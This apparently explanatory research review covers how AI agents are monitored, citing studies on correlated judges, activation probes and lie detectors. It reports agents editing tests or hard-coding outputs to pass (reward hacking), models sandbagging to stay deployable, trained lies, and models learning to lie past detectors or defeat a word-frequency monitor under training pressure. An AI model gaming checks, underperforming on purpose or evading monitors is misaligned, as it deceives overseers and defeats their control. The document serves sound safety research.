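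If the agent wrote its tests from the requirements before seeing the code, it would avoid copying the code's bugs into the tests. But if it has misunderstood a requirement, it can still make the same mistake in both the tests and the program. The tests are independent of that misunderstanding only if a person or another source supplies the expected results.

A formal proof checker offers the strongest protection against faulty reasoning. The agent writes its argument in a precise language, such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows the rules, so the model's confidence and writing style can't affect the result. But if the agent translates the user's problem into Lean incorrectly, the checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, it can confirm that a budget of 798 is below a limit of 900, but not that the client set the limit at 900.

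### Does it help to monitor the monitor?

Adding more monitors quickly brings diminishing returns if they share errors. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten small-model judges with an average correlation of 0.206 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. However many judges the group adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 4.9 in this case. With a correlation of 0.56, the limit is only 1.8. These numbers describe how much statistical evidence the votes contain, not how often the majority will be right.

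A second monitor that reviews only the first monitor's alarms can remove false ones but cannot recover a missed error. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier, for example, checked whether the flaws listed by the verifier were real. To catch missed errors, a second monitor has to examine steps that the first one approved, and it may raise new false alarms on those steps. If two independent monitors each flag 5% of correct steps and the agent stops when either raises an alarm, it will stop at almost 10% of correct steps.

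An extra monitor can also replace one model's blind spots with another's. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a smaller Qwen model audited a larger one's conclusions. The remaining errors had a similarity of 0.62 with the smaller model's errors as a judge, but only 0.34 with the larger model's. Song describes another problem in an earlier pilot study, where later reviewers could see earlier reviewers' conclusions and simply agreed with them. Hiding those conclusions should make the later reviews more informative.

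The most useful way to check a monitor may be to test it on cases with known outcomes, including mistakes the agent made naturally. A developer could then measure how often each monitor misses an error and how often both miss the same one. The monitor should receive these cases exactly as it would in use, because GPT-5 rated its own code less accurately when the request for a rating came as a follow-up.

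## Can a monitor catch an agent that is not trying to be right?

A monitor can catch an agent that breaks a rule on purpose, but only if it checks the agent's conduct against that rule. Checking whether the agent reached its goal isn't enough, because the agent may have reached it by breaking the rule.

Suppose a program that adds up travel costs returns 898 for 327 + 471, while a software test expects 798. An agent has to repair the program so that it passes the test. It could go wrong in three ways:

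- a slip: it plans the right repair but types the wrong variable name
- a mistake: it blames the currency conversion and rewrites that instead
- a violation: it edits the test to expect 898

The test still fails after the slip or the mistake but passes after the violation, so a monitor of task success does not flag the violation. A monitor trained on the developer's rules, which forbid changing the test, might flag it. Researchers call this kind of violation reward hacking, because the agent earns a reward or a passing grade without doing the work.

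A violation may also leave more evidence inside the agent. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital holds no knowledge of its error for a monitor to find. An agent that edits a test may well represent somewhere in its activations that the program is still broken. (A violation is "deliberate" here if the forbidden step was part of the agent's plan, whether or not the agent has intentions like a person's.)

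### How does the brain respond to deliberate errors?

Fu and colleagues define error monitoring as the rapid detection of performance that "deviates from the intended goal". By this definition, someone who presses the wrong key on purpose has made no error. The theory that the brain compares a command with a prediction of the intended action also implies that there is no error, because the command would match the prediction.

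In *Losing the error related negativity (ERN)*, Stemmer, Witzke and Schoenle (2001) recorded people's brain activity while they made genuine errors in one task and faked errors in another. The ERN followed the genuine errors but not the faked ones.

One possible reason is that the ERN reflects an attempt to cancel the action. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* reports that people hold a wrong key down for less time than a right one, and that the size and timing of the ERN vary with how long they hold it. Someone who presses the wrong key on purpose has no reason to cancel. Varga, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Error Cancellation During Early Task Performance*, found the same early release when people misapplied a rule they had just learned, so the effect isn't limited to slips in well-practised tasks, although these people were still trying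 to follow the rule.

Breaking a rule seems to cause conflict. *Taking the chance!* describes experiments in which people took longer to make a response when it was labeled a rule violation than when the same response was labeled a rule inversion. The proposed explanation is that thinking of the rule activates the response that obeys it, which the person then has to suppress.

Imhof and Rüsseler (2019), in *Performance Monitoring and Correct Response Significance in Conscientious Individuals*, looked for this conflict in brain recordings. Volunteers normally pressed the left key for a circle and the right key for a square. A fifth of the trials carried the instruction "Commit an error" and another fifth "Reverse the rules", both of which called for the opposite key. People were slower than usual under both instructions, but no slower when told to commit an error than when told to reverse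 the rules. Neither instruction measurably changed the ERN or the smaller, similar signal that follows correct responses.

When the experiment's instruction was to commit an error, the researchers counted absent-mindedly following the original rule as a wrong response. Across all the instructions, wrong responses produced a larger signal than right ones, and the researchers found no reliable difference between instructions. The signal therefore seems to depend on what people are trying to do at the moment rather than on the original rule.

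This evidence is weak. Imhof and Rüsseler excluded 18 of their 46 volunteers for making too few errors, and the rest made about seven usable errors each on the violation trials, fewer than the recommended minimum of 15. Some volunteers said they had treated the two instructions as one. Being told to break a rule may also make breaking it feel permitted, so neither this study nor Stemmer and colleagues' shows what happens when people cheat for their own benefit.

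If an agent's monitor worked like the ERN, it would probably not flag an edited test. A monitor that detects response conflict might do better, but only if the agent was also inclined to obey the rule it was breaking.

### Learning to recognise a shortcut

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained monitors directly on cheating. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve each programming problem and saw the test results after each failed attempt. In one version of the task, it could edit the test. In the other, it could change only the program, but it could still cheat by writing the expected outputs into the code. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the 173,561 runs, and a simple rule labeled the rest.

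The monitors' performance depended heavily on how the training data was labelled. An agent may tamper with one part of a test and still fail another. If researchers label only successful cheating as bad, they count such a run as acceptable. Where the agent could edit the test, only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the training data counted as successful. Seven monitors trained with this label had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for telling shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem, and six of them did worse than chance. The same seven designs scored 0.95 to 0.998 when Jiang and colleagues trained them to recognise any attempt at a shortcut.

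The table compares four monitors of such attempts. Every AUROC compares runs on the same problem, which controls for difficulty.

| Monitor | Agent can edit the test | Agent can't edit the test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to check the work | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Classifier on 22 features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Probe on activations while the agent writes | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Probes and file features combined | 0.996 | 0.999 |

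The probe gives each token a score and averages the eight highest. It performs excellently, but so does the classifier that doesn't use activations. Editing a test leaves obvious traces in the file, so these results are poor evidence that the probe detects hidden knowledge of wrongdoing. The first row also gives reason for caution about self-checking, because the same model, asked to review the work, was much worse at recognising shortcuts when the agent could edit the test.

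The probe's main advantage is that it can work before the files are finished. Its AUROC was 0.83 a quarter of the way through the agent's last turn and 0.92 halfway through. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also reports that signs of reward hacking often appear in activations before they appear in the output. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels in that study recorded whether the text came from a cheating or a normal version of the model. A probe could do well on such labels partly by detecting the version.

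Jiang and colleagues also staged their cases. Their prompt told the agent to make the test pass "by any means necessary", and the version with a protected test explicitly allowed hard-coded outputs. The agent was arguably doing as it was told, like the volunteers instructed to commit an error. Without the permission to hard-code, shortcuts on protected tests fell from 22% of runs to 0.9%. But where the agent could edit the test, removing "by any means necessary" did not reduce shortcuts, which occurred in 19.5% of runs, compared with 16.3% before.

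The monitors mostly kept working on these unprompted shortcuts. Where the agent could edit the test, they caught 76 to 96% of the shortcuts and flagged 1.5 to 3% of honest runs, although the thresholds were meant to flag 1%. This is encouraging evidence that the monitors transfer to a new prompt, but it doesn't show that a monitor trained on edited tests would recognise another kind of violation, such as concealing a failed payment.

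### Can a probe detect a lie?

A more general monitor would look for deception. If an agent internally represents the program as broken, but edits the test and then tells the user the program works, it has lied.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute, first on 31 models they had prompted to lie about trivia and then on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One of the 13 learned to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. It used the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

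The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

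These detectors are far less useful on trained lies, which are probably closer to the case that worries developers. Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, since the AUROC of the probe on the answer fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75. A better threshold would help, but an AUROC of 0.75 is too low to accuse an agent of lying with confidence.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this detector because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning revealed what the lying model believed.

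They made this selection because, under their definition, a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it states. In seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, they found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model might deny something false simply because training taught it that reply. A probe that doesn't flag the reply would then be right, even though it counts as a miss under the label. But verifying a belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test a detector only on lies they can already expose some other way.

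A probe can also learn the wrong property from its labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier probes had learned to detect obedience. In one test, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the replies "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, so they tended to rate the false reply as more honest. The exception performed badly in most of the other tests.

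In the software test example, if the user has told the agent to make the test pass by any means, a probe that tracks obedience could classify the tampering as honest.

Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play characters such as a flat-earther, whose false statements contradict what the model normally says. One earlier probe separated true and false replies with an AUROC of 0.90 when each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, but only 0.33 when both followed the kind of prompt used for the flat-earther. A new probe, trained partly on cases where the model was told to answer wrongly, scored 0.98 in both conditions. Better training data helps, but the researchers chose that data to remove the confusions they tested for, and they expect that others remain.

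There is still a reasonable case that activations contain usable evidence of deception. Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, and that one probe kept some of its signal on trained lies. They conclude that such detectors could contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. An internal monitor would be most valuable for lies that the transcript alone doesn't reveal, but *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly lies of this kind.

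### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried asking the agent itself. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first answers and then writes a "confession", a report that lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and mentions any doubts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits changes the reward for its original answer.

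The judge can be fooled, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing, and a cheat has a 50% chance. Suppose also that denying the cheat convinces the judge half the time, while pointing to the edited line convinces it 90% of the time. The agent then gets the most reward by cheating and confessing. The argument depends on misconduct being easier to verify once somebody has pointed it out.

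One experiment tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, so the judge caught fewer and fewer failures. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The result supports the argument, although a word count is unusually easy to confirm. A claim that an agent chose a poor hotel to save itself effort would be much harder to check.

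A later training run was evaluated on tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective as a result, rather than that it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. Full confessions became less common only on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which models found out that they would not be deployed if they scored above 50%. In most of the doubtful cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so to stay below the limit.

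Models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. This is almost the reverse of the human ERN, which follows genuine slips but disappears when people fake errors. Confession may be most useful for violations, and other monitors would still be needed to detect mistakes. Confession also comes too late to prevent either, and a model might answer honestly about the rules in its report but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

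In many of OpenAI's comparisons, a monitor that read the model's confession did worse than one that read its reasoning. But some of those comparisons were poor tests of confessions, because they measured whether a hint had influenced the answer rather than whether the model had done anything wrong.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

Confession training does not change the task reward. A developer could instead lower that reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm, just as developers reward models for accurate self-checks. The agent can then earn more by behaving better or by avoiding alarms in some other way. This training pressure can make misconduct harder for a monitor to detect.

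Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, obtained both outcomes. They wrote about 65,000 conversations with AI models' help, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply, and used a probe to help label them. A truthful reply was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. The last value represents reviewers who prefer a pleasant falsehood if they don't notice it. If the detector catches a share p of lies, an average lie earns

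2 × (1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A lie earns less on average than the 1 point for the truth whenever p is above one third. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, an average lie would earn only 0.29 points. Yet after training, 93% of the model's replies were lies. The model must have learned to tell lies that the detector misses, and almost all of its replies did fall below the detector's threshold.

Three conditions favoured honesty:

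- Detection rate: with a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's replies were lies. The switch to mostly lying came when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75%.
- Less exploration: the results above come from a method in which the model tries out several replies of its own and learns from their rewards. When it learned from fixed pairs of replies instead, it lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.
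- Staying close to an honest model: training can include a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought lying close to zero, while weakening it produced about 90% undetected lies.

The detector read the original model's activations and labeled the data before the final training began, so the study can't show whether an agent would change its activations to avoid a monitor that reads them. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave expect that larger models might need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

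Jiang and colleagues did put their monitor inside the training loop. Their agent's reward was

reward = pass − λ × monitor's score

Here "pass" is 1 if the program passes the visible test and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor's score runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows results after up to 120 training steps on one mixture of problems. The second column assumes a monitor score of 1.

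| Penalty (λ) | Reward for a detected cheat that passes | Cheats among passing programs | Honest passes, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An honest failure earns 0. With λ at 0.5, even a cheat that the monitor detects with certainty earns more than 0, so an agent that can't solve the problem still gains by cheating. The penalty has to make detected cheating earn less than honest failure. In another set of runs, λ = 2 was enough to reduce cheating to 2.4%.

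The agent also became better at the task. With strong penalties, 16 to 17% of attempts were honest programs that passed both the visible test and a hidden one, compared with 3 to 6% without a penalty. Strong penalties based on a different probe, which read activations after the question "Did you respond truthfully?", worked about as well. The strength of the penalty seems to have mattered more than which of the two probes was used.

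A monitor based on word frequencies failed under the same strong penalty. By step 240, its AUROC on the agent's passing programs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheats again made up 46% of passing programs during training. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training.

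The evidence that the probes work as penalties comes from one small model trained for at most 360 steps, and nobody in that study deliberately tried to defeat them. A developer who repeatedly changes the training until the reserved monitor stops raising alarms is also, in effect, training against it.
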